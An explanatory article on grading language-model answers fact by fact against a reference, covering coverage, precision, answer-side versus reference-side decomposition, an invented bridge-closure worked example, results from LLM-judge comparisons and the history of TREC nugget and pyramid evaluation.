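# Grading answers against facts taken from a reference: what such grades miss

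## What it means to grade an answer fact by fact

In fact-by-fact grading, a grader splits a written answer into small statements, checks each one separately and reports the share that passed. Researchers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search, because these models write long answers that mix true and false statements.

Grounded evaluation judges an answer against a reference, which can be a model answer or a set of source documents. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) describes a common setting, in which a system receives a question and documents retrieved by a search step. The system must answer from those documents, with citations, even where they contradict what the model learned in training. In one type of *GroUSE* test for graders, the documents contain absurd information, the answer repeats it, and the grader passes only if it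 gives the answer full marks. A grounded grade therefore measures whether the reference supports an answer, which is separate from whether the answer is true.

The grader is now often another language model, which researchers call a judge. It is given the question, the reference and the answer, and it outputs a verdict. People can do this too, but comparing long answers with several documents is slow and expensive.

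### From one mark to many small checks

Holistic grading, the simplest method, gives the whole answer one mark. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from analytic grading, which scores each quality of the answer separately, and from atomic grading, where every criterion is a yes-or-no statement. They date the move away from single marks to the years up to 2023. A single score revealed little about why a model had succeeded or failed, and models such as GPT-4 had become capable enough to work through explicit criteria.

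*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people write down which pieces of information matter in an answer, and that the model only look for those pieces. Annotators find it hard to give a long response to a complex task a single score, and they revise their standards as they work, so they may judge the last answer in a batch by a different standard from the first. Showing them an LLM judge's mark to correct does not help much, because people tend to agree with the machine even when it is wrong. A written list makes the standard explicit, can be used for every system, and lets anyone trace a disagreement to a particular item.

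These are good arguments that a list of facts is easy to inspect, but a list can be explicit and reusable and still omit half of what matters.

Even small checks require judgment. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) had models describe city neighbourhoods from a supplied sheet of figures, then compared how a human annotator and a judge model, Claude Fable 5.1, labelled 2,203 small statements from the descriptions. The two chose the same one of four labels for 85% of the statements and disagreed on the other 330. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was a respectable 0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement.

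### Facts, claims and two proportions

A reference fact is one small checkable statement from the reference. Information-retrieval researchers call it a nugget. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) repeats the field's working definition of a nugget as a fact for which an assessor can decide, yes or no, whether a response contains it. The response can word the fact differently as long as the meaning is the same.

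A claim is the unit in the answer that corresponds to a fact in the reference. Perez gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which contains three claims, any of which could be wrong while the others are right. Splitting a text into claims or facts is called decomposition, and a grader can apply it to the reference, the answer, both or neither.

Two proportions follow:

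coverage = reference facts that the answer contains ÷ all reference facts

precision = claims that the standard supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Coverage is also called recall. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) computes it this way, dividing the number of covered nuggets by the number of "gold" nuggets, which people listed by hand. Pradeep and colleagues use a stricter version as their main score. They count only the vital facts, those that a good answer must contain, and give no credit for a partial match. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, their judge found that a sample answer only partially supported the fact that rulers exchanged slaves for firearms, so that fact adds zero to the strict score.

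They also compared fully automatic scoring with scoring in which people edited the fact lists and did the matching themselves, using 36 questions. The two methods' rankings of whole systems agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.887, where 1 means an identical order. Their rankings within single questions agreed less, with an average tau of 0.490. A coverage score can therefore be reliable when averaged over many questions, even if it is unreliable for any one answer.

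Coverage has a blind spot that follows from its formula: nothing the answer adds can lower it. An answer could contain every reference fact, add twenty falsehoods and still score 1. Precision is the usual remedy, and Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)

The choice between coverage and F1 changes what counts as a fault. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for Albert Einstein's country of birth, answers Germany, and adds the size of Germany's population. Coverage ignores the addition, while F1 treats it as an error even if the figure is accurate. Dietz offers a narrower penalty, an "avoid" category for wrong or off-topic statements, but it works only for statements that someone thought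 to list.

The word "supported" can leave unclear which of the two proportions a grader means. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) uses a labelling scheme in which a correct answer that leaves out some reference content is only "partially supported". Zhang then labelled 60 answers by hand and departed from the scheme on nine, all of them factually correct but incomplete. One gave December 6, 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, but the reference also covered the amendment's passage. Zhang advises first deciding whether a label means factual correctness or coverage of one particular reference.

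### Six cases

Coverage and precision are enough to grade an answer only if the reference is complete and correct. When the reference may be incomplete or incorrect, a grader can encounter six cases. The table assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the grader checks claims only against the reference.

| Case | Effect on the grade | Is the effect deserved? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains a reference fact | Raises coverage and precision | Only if the reference fact is true |
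| The answer lacks a reference fact | Lowers coverage | Only if the reference fact is true and relevant |
| A claim is true and outside the reference | Lowers precision | No, if the claim is relevant |
| A claim is false and outside the reference | Lowers precision | Yes |
| A claim contradicts a correct reference fact | Lowers coverage and precision | Yes |
| A claim contradicts a wrong reference fact | Lowers coverage and precision | No, if the claim is true |

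A claim is "outside the reference", or out-of-reference, if the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) states the distinctions in logical terms, for a document D, a body of outside knowledge E and a sentence s. D supports s if s follows from D, and contradicts s if the negation of s follows from D. If neither holds, s is "Out-Dependent" if it follows from D and E together, and "Fabricated" if it does not. One summary in the paper's data credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles, while the document mentions only green jackets. To connect the two, a reader needs to know that the Masters champion receives a green jacket.

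Of the 2,044 labelled summary sentences, about 9% were Out-Dependent and 12% Fabricated. A grader that checks only the document cannot tell these two groups apart. The terminology can also confuse readers, because *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) uses "factual hallucination" for content that is correct about the world but inconsistent with the source, while most readers take the term to mean a falsehood.

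In practice, too, contradicting a claim differs from not addressing it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the summaries at the top of Google's search results into 98,020 claims and checked them against the pages that the summaries cite. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, did not address 7.0%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. In one contradiction, an overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages describe a flyby. Another overview said that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival, which may be true, but no cited page mentioned AXS. The paper accurately reports the combined 11.0% as unsupported. Reading that figure as an error rate would mean counting the claims that the pages did not address as false, and these make up nearly two-thirds of it.

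Some graders deliberately treat claims that the reference doesn't mention the same as claims that contradict it. Ru and colleagues assume the reference answer is complete and correct, so they define any claim that does not follow from it as "incorrect". This assumption does little harm for a question like where Einstein was born, but it is a strong one for an open question. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only references inherit the gaps in them.

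Perez makes more distinctions, with one label for where a claim comes from and another for whether it is correct. In a worked passage about Paris, "over 90 restaurants" misreads the supplied sheet, which lists 79. The name of the Marais district is correct but comes from outside the sheet. A count of three metro stations is a hallucination, because the sheet has nothing on transit and nothing else supports the number. When the sheet conflicts with the real world, Perez grades by the sheet. That is reasonable in a test of whether models use the data they are given, but if a model used its own knowledge to correct an error in the sheet, the correction would be labeled a "hallucination".

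Ding and colleagues exclude this sixth case by assuming that D and E never contradict each other. This may not hold for real references. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert audit of physics tests, sorts apparent failures into three groups. In a model error, the only kind that counts against the model, the reference solution is right and the answer is wrong. In a grader error, both are right but the grader fails to recognise the match, often because the answer is written in a different but equivalent mathematical form. A benchmark error is a defect in the test, such as a wrong reference solution.

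### One bridge closure, graded twice

In an invented example, someone asks why the Marle Bridge is closed and what to do about it. Ten true facts are relevant to the question. The reference lists six facts. Five are true, and one, the month of reopening, is false. Answer B repeats the reference exactly.

| True fact | Reference | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on 3 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
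| Inspectors found cracks in two girders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No motor vehicle may cross | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The repair costs £4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The county ordered the closure | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bridge reopens in November | No: September | Yes | No: September |
| Pedestrians may still cross | No | Yes | No |
| The number 12 bus takes the ring road | No | Yes | No |
| The ferry is free until the reopening | No | No | No |
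| Heavy lorries must use the motorway bridge | No | No | No |

Answer A also claims that the bridge dates from 1931. This is false, and the bridge's date is not among the ten relevant facts. In total, A makes eight claims: four match true facts in the reference, two are true but not in the reference, one is false and not in the reference, and one correctly contradicts the reference.

| | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
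|---|---|---|---|
| A against the reference | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.57 |
| B against the reference | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A against the truth | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 0.78 |
| B against the truth | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.63 |

B does better on every measure against the reference but worse on every measure against the truth. A real grader would have only the measures against the reference, which are in the first two rows.

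A's precision is too low by 3/8. The claims about pedestrians and the bus, which are true but not in the reference, account for 2/8, and the correct month accounts for 1/8. The 1931 claim doesn't contribute to the gap because it fails under both standards. Still, a grader using only the reference has no better reason to reject 1931 than to reject the bus diversion.

A's coverage of 0.67 is close to the correct 0.70 only because two errors in the reference nearly cancel. Correcting September to November in the reference would raise A from 4/6 to 5/6, since A has the right month. Adding the four missing facts, two of which A contains, would then lower it to 7/10. The one reference fact that A really missed, the county's order, rightly counts against it under both standards.

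Both flaws in the reference raise B's scores. By copying the wrong month, B gained an undeserved 1/6 in both precision and coverage. Counting the four facts missing from the reference then lowers B's coverage from 5/6 to 5/10, so the omissions account for two-thirds of the inflation in coverage. Each answer contains exactly one false claim, and a wrong reopening month counts the same as a wrong construction date, though only the wrong month would disrupt anyone's plans.

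A overtakes B only when both flaws in the reference are fixed. If the month is corrected but the four facts are still missing, A and B tie on coverage at 5/6, and B leads on precision by 5/6 to 5/8. If the four facts are added but the month is still wrong, they tie on coverage at 6/10, and B leads on precision by 6/6 to 6/8.

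## Choosing which text to split: the reference, the answer, both or neither

The bridge tables show both coverage and precision, which requires a list of the facts in the reference and a list of the claims in the answer. Many graders make only one of these lists, and some make neither. That choice determines which faults can affect the grade, whichever model does the judging.

### Four designs applied to the bridge

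Answer-side decomposition splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the reference. The judge finds four of Answer A's eight claims there, so A's precision is 4/8. A doesn't say who ordered the closure, but this doesn't affect its precision, because the judge checks only the claims A makes. FActScore and SAFE, two well-known answer-side graders, check claims against outside evidence instead of a fixed reference, but they also don't detect omitted facts.

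Reference-side decomposition splits the reference, here into six facts. The judge looks for each fact in A and finds four, so coverage is 4/6. The county's order and the September reopening count simply as missing. The judge never examines A's claims about pedestrians, the bus and 1931.

Two-sided decomposition does both jobs and takes fourteen checks for Answer A. The grader then has to report two numbers or merge them into one.

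In holistic grading, the judge works without a list. It may notice any of the differences, but nothing makes it look for a particular one, and its single mark doesn't show which ones it noticed.

| Case | Example | Answer-side | Reference-side | Two-sided | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a reference fact | A gives the closure date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Lacks a reference fact | A omits the county's order | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
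| True claim outside the reference | Pedestrians may cross | Yes, as unsupported | No | Yes, as unsupported | Possibly |
| False claim outside the reference | The bridge dates from 1931 | Yes, as unsupported | No | Yes, as unsupported | Possibly |
| Contradicts a correct reference fact | A variant of A says 13 March | Yes | Only as a missing fact | Yes | Possibly |
| Contradicts a wrong reference fact | A says November | Yes, as an error | Only as a missing fact | Yes, as an error | Possibly |

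None of the four designs makes up for the flaws in the reference. A judge that has only the reference still can't distinguish the detail about pedestrians from the one about 1931, and it gives Answer B full marks under every design.

### The four designs on the same questions

Zhang compared these designs using four prompts. In a single call, the judge received a question, a reference and an answer, and returned one of three labels: supported, partially supported or unsupported. The answer-side prompt also required lists of supported and unsupported claims, and the reference-side prompt required lists of covered and missing reference facts. The two-sided prompt required all four lists. The holistic prompt required the judge to consider correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style without splitting the answer. Only the label counted towards accuracy, so a judge could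 list every missing fact correctly and still be marked wrong for choosing the wrong label.

The questions came from three existing datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with a list of correct answers. Zhang made two rows from each question, or 400 per dataset. In one row the answer was a word-for-word copy of the reference, with the label "supported". The other row depended on the dataset:

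- For TruthfulQA, it was one of the dataset's wrong answers, with the label "unsupported".
- For ASQA, it was the first half of the dataset's sub-questions, each with a short answer, and the label was "partially supported".
- For QAMPARI, it was the first half of the answer list, also with the label "partially supported".

The labels therefore follow from how Zhang built the rows.

Three judges ran all four designs: Anthropic's Opus-4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Anthropic's Sonnet-4.6 ran only the answer-side and holistic designs. Every design labelled at least 94% of the copied answers correctly, but the designs differed on the other 200 rows of each dataset. The table gives the share of these rows that each judge labelled correctly, in the order Opus-4.6, GPT-4.1, Gemini Flash Lite.

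| Design | ASQA, incomplete answers | QAMPARI, incomplete lists | TruthfulQA, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | .555, .160, .125 | .950, .865, .905 | .950, .960, .930 |
| Reference-side | .950, .870, .745 | .990, 1.000, .995 | .970, .955, .915 |
| Two-sided | .800, .610, .520 | .965, .995, .990 | .960, .960, .935 |
| Holistic | .700, .465, .455 | .985, .995, .995 | .940, .940, .870 |

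The differences are by far the largest in the ASQA column. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. One question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928, while the answer gives only the 1923 date. With the answer-side prompt, Opus-4.6 found the date in the reference and returned "supported", but with the reference-side and holistic prompts it returned "partially supported".

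Over all 400 ASQA rows, the reference-side design was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than the holistic one. The holistic design was in turn 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than the answer-side one across all four judges. The ASQA label favours the reference-side design because it records whether half of the reference is missing, and a reference-side judge checks almost exactly that. The result is therefore good evidence that the design enforces completeness against a reference, but not that it judges facts better.

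The answer-side design did better than the holistic one on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. For example, one answer gives the right as the side of the road you have to drive on, but according to the reference it depends on the country. Opus-4.6 returned "unsupported" with the answer-side prompt and a lenient "partially supported" with the holistic prompt. The answer-side design did significantly better for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet-4.6, winning on twelve questions and losing on none with each. For the other two judges, the difference came down to four questions. The reference-side design did about as well as the answer-side one, probably because a contradiction can be found by splitting either text.

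The designs also differ in cost. These are the average numbers of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per grade with Opus-4.6:

| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | 336 | 570 | 803 |
| Reference-side | 327 | 631 | 862 |
| Two-sided | 431 | 852 | 1,258 |
| Holistic | 365 | 493 | 511 |

Across the three judges, splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than holistic grading on ASQA and 63–69% more on QAMPARI. It made grading much more accurate on ASQA but barely helped on QAMPARI, because the holistic judge already detected nearly every half-length list there.

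### Why two lists did worse than one

In Zhang's comparison, the two-sided design detected fewer omissions than the reference-side design, even though it makes all the same checks. On ASQA it beat holistic grading, but it did worse than the reference-side design on 30 to 54 of the 200 questions, depending on the judge, and better on at most five.

Zhang didn't test why, but the prompts suggest a reason. They don't define the three labels, and the two-sided prompt doesn't explain how to turn two lists into one label. When a judge grades half of an ASQA answer, every claim in it passes but some reference facts are missing. The two-sided judge has to decide whether the missing facts matter after seeing that every claim passed, while a reference-side judge sees only the check of the reference facts.

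A clinical experiment supports this explanation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from medical notes and measured how often a judge scored the damaged note below the intact one, using the consultation transcript as the reference. Guessing would give 0.5. A judge that gave the whole note one score reached 0.570. Adding a list of the transcript's facts to its prompt, while still asking for one score, raised this to 0.634. A pipeline that returned "present" or "absent" for each fact on a similar list reached 0.786, so the list alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Even with the list, the single-score judge used only four different scores for 198 notes, so its grades left out much of the information the list could have provided.

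Another possible explanation is that the two-sided prompt requires too much work in one call. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran judges on nine sets of human-graded texts, once with the whole rubric in each call and once with one criterion per call. Their main conclusions were the same either way. This is only weak evidence against overload, because they were mainly comparing language models with cheaper classifiers, and their judges returned a separate verdict for each criterion even when given the whole rubric.

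The rule for combining checks can matter more than the checks themselves. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had judges grade security reports against checklists. With one model-written checklist, 5.6% of the correct reports passed when every check had to succeed. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, with no change in the judge's answers. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also reports that splitting a holistic rubric into parts doesn't consistently improve a judge's agreement with human graders, and that the result depends on how the parts are combined.

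A two-sided grader is safer if it computes coverage and precision separately and reports both. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) does this for long answers, labelling claims "supported", "contradicted" or "not supported" and reference facts "covered" or "not covered". On one set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have ranked above GPT-4o-mini on coverage alone (44.4% against 42.6%), but its precision was lower (28.6% against 38.6%). It made about eight claims for every reference fact, while GPT-4o-mini made about five.

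Precision can be low because an answer includes true statements that the reference leaves out. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) graded answers about patients' histories this way and found precision between 0.17 and 0.63 across the systems they tested. When they checked the answers to 50 questions against the full patient records, the records supported 99.2% of the statements, so most of the extra material was true.

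### Asking the judge for completeness

Zhang's main answer-side prompt doesn't mention completeness, while the holistic prompt does, so the comparison may look unfair. So Zhang wrote a second answer-side prompt that told the judge to focus on "factual accuracy and completeness". On a sample of 50 ASQA rows, Opus-4.6 scored .78 with both answer-side prompts, while three versions of the holistic prompt scored .88 to .94.

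The new prompt stated the goal but left the procedure unchanged. The judge still listed the answer's claims, checked each one and filled in lists of supported and unsupported claims. It never went through the reference, and it had nowhere to write down a missing fact. Zhang also tested two simpler explanations. Raising the limit on output length from 128 to 512 tokens left the holistic design ahead, so lack of space probably isn't the cause. The output format may be part of the cause. A holistic judge that had to use the answer-side format scored .80 with Opus-4.6, close to the answer-side design's .78 and well below the .88 of the ordinary holistic prompt.

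Judges also have trouble with omissions in other tasks. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models an original document and an edited copy. The three models they tested on insertions found nearly all the lines added to poems, but were far worse at naming lines that had been removed. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped a lot. Fu and colleagues suspect that omissions are hard to detect because the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate one part of a text to another, cannot attend to text that isn't there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models reviewing lists of acceptable answers noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

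Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of a judge that gave each clinical note a single verdict or score. All eight were good at spotting added or altered content, at 0.79 to 0.94 on the same scale, and poor at spotting omissions, at 0.50 to 0.63. Adding completeness to the instructions made the judges flag more of the damaged notes, but they also flagged more of the intact ones, up to 32%, so they did not become much better at telling the two apart. More reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, still well below the pipeline's 0.786. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that judges performed close to chance when separating complete from incomplete answers to medical questions.

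Still, a holistic judge that isn't told to check completeness can do worse. In Asgari and colleagues' experiment, one judge giving a free-form verdict passed every security report that omitted a planted finding, and two other judges passed 75% and 83% of these reports. Six hand-written checks per task caught every planted flaw while passing about 96% of the correct reports.

Checking an answer against a list of reference facts is less effective at catching added or altered content. On the full set of notes, the pipeline of Fox and colleagues reached 0.795 on omissions but only 0.661 on added or altered content, where the best single-score judge reached 0.939. The same weakness is why 1931 went undetected in the bridge example. A grader that has to catch omissions as well as added or altered content needs both kinds of check.

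### Changing the reference

Zhang also tested how much the answer-side and holistic judges depended on the reference, using 40 TruthfulQA rows and 50 ASQA rows. Keeping only the reference's first sentence lowered accuracy on ASQA by 20 to 24 points for both designs, but the labels stayed the same. If the shortened reference contains only the half that the answer gives, "supported" becomes the right verdict, yet the test counts it as an error. The drop therefore shows that the judges were using the reference, not that they had become worse at reading it.

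Cutting the references made no difference on TruthfulQA, perhaps because one-sentence references stayed whole. Removing the reference altogether lowered accuracy there from at least .95 to between .55 and .75.

The reference-swap test is harder to interpret. When Zhang replaced each reference with one from another example, 34–50% of the ASQA verdicts changed, but no more than 5% of the TruthfulQA verdicts did. Judges that strictly followed an unrelated reference should have changed every ASQA verdict to "unsupported", along with the half of the TruthfulQA verdicts that had been "supported". The judges may have fallen back on their own knowledge, but then removing the reference should have done less damage on TruthfulQA. Some swaps may also have changed nothing, because the two rows made from each question share a reference. If only the incomplete or wrong answer in each pair received an unrelated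 reference, a strict judge would change half of the ASQA verdicts and none of the TruthfulQA ones, close to the result. Zhang's description isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the swap test can't show that judges ignore their references.

### Two checks that limit the result

The advantage of splitting the reference depends on labels that treat every omission as a fault. Zhang labelled a sample of 60 rows by hand, ten pairs of answers from each dataset, and accepted nine incomplete answers as correct. All nine came from ASQA, and they were enough to reverse the ranking of the designs.

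| Judge | Labels as constructed: answer-side, holistic, reference-side | Labels by hand: answer-side, holistic, reference-side |
|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | 53, 55, 59 | 54, 52, 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49, 50, 56 | 54, 53, 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48, 50, 55 | 55, 53, 52 |

The verdicts are the same on both sides of the table. With the reference-side prompt, Opus-4.6 had flagged all nine answers as incomplete, so nine correct verdicts became errors under the new labels.

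The nine omissions don't seem equally harmless. One answer names the actor who played Zordon in the early Power Rangers episodes and leaves out a later voice actor. Another, about the release of the game Fortnite on Android, gives the date of a test version for Samsung phones and omits the general release two months later, which is what most people asking would want to know. A different annotator could reasonably have rejected that answer.

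Zhang was the only annotator and doesn't claim to have labelled the rows without seeing the judges' output. The answer-side and holistic designs are also only one or two rows apart under the new labels. People can disagree widely about completeness. In *CARE* (2026), a study of automatic error flags for medical summaries, the measured rate of missed omissions on one dataset was 6.7% using one clinician's labels and 21.0% using another's. The ranking on the 60 rows depends on the standard, but we can't tell from them which standard most people would apply.

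For the other check, Zhang used answers that Opus-4.6 and Sonnet-4.6 had each written to 50 ASQA questions. Each full answer received the label "supported", and a shortened version, meant to be its first third, received the label "partially supported". The reference-side judges accepted only 16–38% of the full answers, depending on which model judged and which one wrote. The holistic judges accepted 28–78%.

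The labels can't establish whether the reference-side design is far too strict for natural answers, because nobody checked that the full answers covered everything in the reference, and many may not have. A worse problem is that the procedure for shortening answers, which cut the text at each full stop followed by a space, left 25 of the 100 unchanged except for an extra full stop. A judge that gives both versions the same verdict must get one row wrong in each of those pairs, so it can't score above 175 out of 200. The best score in the check was 123, by Gemini Flash Lite with the holistic prompt.

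The test does show that a grader may mark down most ordinary answers if it splits a long reference that covers several readings of the question. This is a fault only if a good answer didn't need to cover all of those readings.

### Correctness or coverage

Most of the design follows once a builder has decided what the grade should mean. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, a builder who thinks "28 July 1923" deserves full marks wants a grade for correctness, while one who would deduct marks for the missing date of the arch wants a grade for coverage of that particular reference.

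Splitting the answer suits a correctness grade because it lets the grader check each of the answer's claims directly. It misses omissions, but those shouldn't lower a correctness grade. Splitting the reference is better for grading coverage, provided that every fact in the reference belongs in a good answer. Otherwise, the grader will penalise answers for leaving out facts that nobody needed.

Some graders need to split both the reference and the answer. For example, a summary of a patient's history can do harm by inventing an allergy or by omitting one. For such cases, the evidence favours two checks with separate scores over a single prompt that combines them. A holistic judge with completeness in its rubric is still worth trying first, because it costs little to run and did as well as any other method on QAMPARI.

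## Where the list of reference facts comes from

The source of the list affects whether all the reference facts belong in a good answer and whether any important ones are missing. Most lists come from one of four sources: one person's answer, several people's answers, a pool of retrieved documents, or the answers of several language models.

### The first nugget lists

The practice began at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of public evaluations that the US standards institute NIST organises. In 2003 TREC added questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", which a single name or date can't answer. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes the pilot, which had 25 questions and eight sets of system answers. For each question, an assessor read all the systems' answers and a definition by the question's author, then listed the facts. The assessor also decided which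 facts were vital; TREC later called the others "okay". The list could not include a fact that no system returned and neither the assessor nor the question's author thought of.

For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" the list had six facts. The three vital ones were his acting career, his accident and his treatment. His autobiography, his campaign on spinal injuries and his campaign on embryo research were labeled "okay". The sample answer contained two of the three vital facts, so its coverage was 2/3.

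The assessors could not work out precision in the same way, because they found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. Voorhees asks how many there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Since coverage doesn't penalise padding, the pilot used length as a rough substitute. An answer could use 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each vital or okay fact it contained, and it lost precision beyond that:

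precision = 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × coverage ÷ (β² × precision + coverage)

The pilot set β to 5, which strongly favours coverage. The Reeve answer contained three listed facts, so its allowance was 300 characters. If the answer had been 400 characters long, its precision would have been 0.75 and its F score 0.67, about the same as its coverage.

Two assessors judged each question separately. Their rankings of the eight systems differed only in the order of two adjacent systems, but the scores differed more. One system scored 0.562 with the question authors' judgments and 0.671 with the other assessors'.

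### One person's view of what matters

A reference written by one person leaves out facts the writer didn't know and facts the writer considered unimportant. The finished list doesn't show why a fact is missing, or whether another writer would have made the same choices.

The vital label has a similar effect, because okay facts don't count towards coverage in TREC's scoring. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, give the example of a question about the F-16 fighter jet. Its only vital fact was that the first F-16s were built in 1974, so an answer without that date scored zero, whatever else it contained. The median system scored zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005.

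For the 2006 evaluation, NIST collected nine sets of vital and okay labels for the same facts. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, print the labels for a question about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward. The original assessor labelled the facts twice. The table shows both sets, one other assessor's labels, and the number of sets in which each fact was vital.

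| Fact | Original assessor | Same assessor, later | Another assessor | Vital in how many of nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The couple had a long courtship | Vital | Okay | Okay | 3 |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | Okay | Okay | Vital | 3 |
| The Queen gave the couple the Wessex titles | Okay | Okay | Okay | 4 |
| All of Edward's siblings' marriages ended in divorce | Okay | Okay | Okay | 2 |
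| Edward arranged for William to look more cheerful in a photo | Okay | Okay | Okay | 0 |
| The wedding was in St George's Chapel, Windsor | Vital | Vital | Okay | 6 |

Suppose each assessor had written a short reference containing only the facts they considered vital. An answer that names only the chapel would have a coverage of 1/2 against the original assessor's reference, 1 against the same person's later one, and 0 against the other assessor's. A builder who used any one of these references would see a precise number and no sign of the disagreement. NIST asked for quick labels, so haste may explain some of the disagreement.

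*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) uses reference answers from ExpertQA, a dataset of questions from specialists in 32 fields, with about six claims per answer. It keeps only the claims that the dataset labels as relevant and at least probably correct. Checking a single answer this way removes errors and digressions, but it can't add facts missing from the answer.

### Several people

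The pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004 for grading summaries, makes disagreement part of the score. Several people each write a reference summary, and a fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. Facts that everyone includes form the top of the pyramid, and a good summary should contain those before it spends space on facts from lower down. The weighted version of coverage is:

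coverage = total weight of the facts in the answer ÷ total weight of all reference facts

If the nine sets of labels for the royal wedding were nine short references, the weights would be the numbers in the last column of the table. The weights add up to 18, so the answer that names only the chapel would score 6/18, or 0.33.

Lin and Demner-Fushman adapted the method to TREC by having nine volunteers label the existing facts as vital or okay, and combining their votes with the original assessor's. This takes much less work than collecting ten references, but the volunteers can only change the weight of facts already on the list, not add ones the original assessor missed. Dang and Lin considered having several assessors write their own lists but decided against it because of the cost. Someone would also have had to match up facts that overlapped or that the assessors had split differently.

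Even so, voting helped. Using one volunteer's labels instead of the official ones gave system rankings with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the year. Rankings from the ten-person pyramid agreed better with each individual's rankings, averaging 0.93 to 0.94. Most of the gain came from adding a second person, and Lin and Demner-Fushman found no significant improvement after that.

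In 2006 the pyramid scores and the single assessor's scores correlated at 0.987 for whole systems and 0.870 for individual questions. The pyramid scores differed significantly in 617 of 1,711 pairs of systems, compared with 557 for the single assessor's scores.

Weighting facts by how many references include them can undervalue a fact that is essential to a few readers but unimportant to everyone else. In the bridge example, the rule that heavy lorries must use the motorway bridge might appear in one reference out of ten, yet it's the most useful fact for a lorry driver.

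Dang and Lin raise the related objection that a pyramid represents an average user who may not exist. They propose scoring an answer against each person's labels and then averaging the scores. For the chapel answer, this gives a coverage of 0.35 instead of 0.33, and in their data the two methods agreed almost perfectly. But neither average shows how much the people disagreed. The chapel answer would score zero against three of the nine sets of labels and get full marks against one.

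### A pool of retrieved documents

A builder can avoid written answers altogether and take the facts from documents. AutoNuggetizer, the system that Pradeep and colleagues built for TREC's 2024 evaluation, does this with language models for 301 questions from the logs of the Bing search engine. It has four steps:

1. **Documents.** An automatic relevance grader called UMBRELA grades passages from a pool of search results. AutoNuggetizer keeps those that are at least "related" to the question.
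2. **Extraction.** GPT-4o goes through the passages and repeatedly updates a list of facts, which starts out empty. Each fact has at most 12 words, and the list can hold 30. The prompt asks for no redundancy, the most important facts first, and a preference for "more interesting information".
3. **Importance.** GPT-4o labels each fact as vital or okay. It sees the question and the facts, but not the passages. AutoNuggetizer then keeps the 20 most important facts.
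4. **Matching.** GPT-4o reads an answer and labels each fact as supported, partially supported or not supported, handling up to ten facts per call.

A true and relevant fact can be left off the list because the search doesn't find it, the relevance grader rejects the passage that contains it, or other facts take up the available places.

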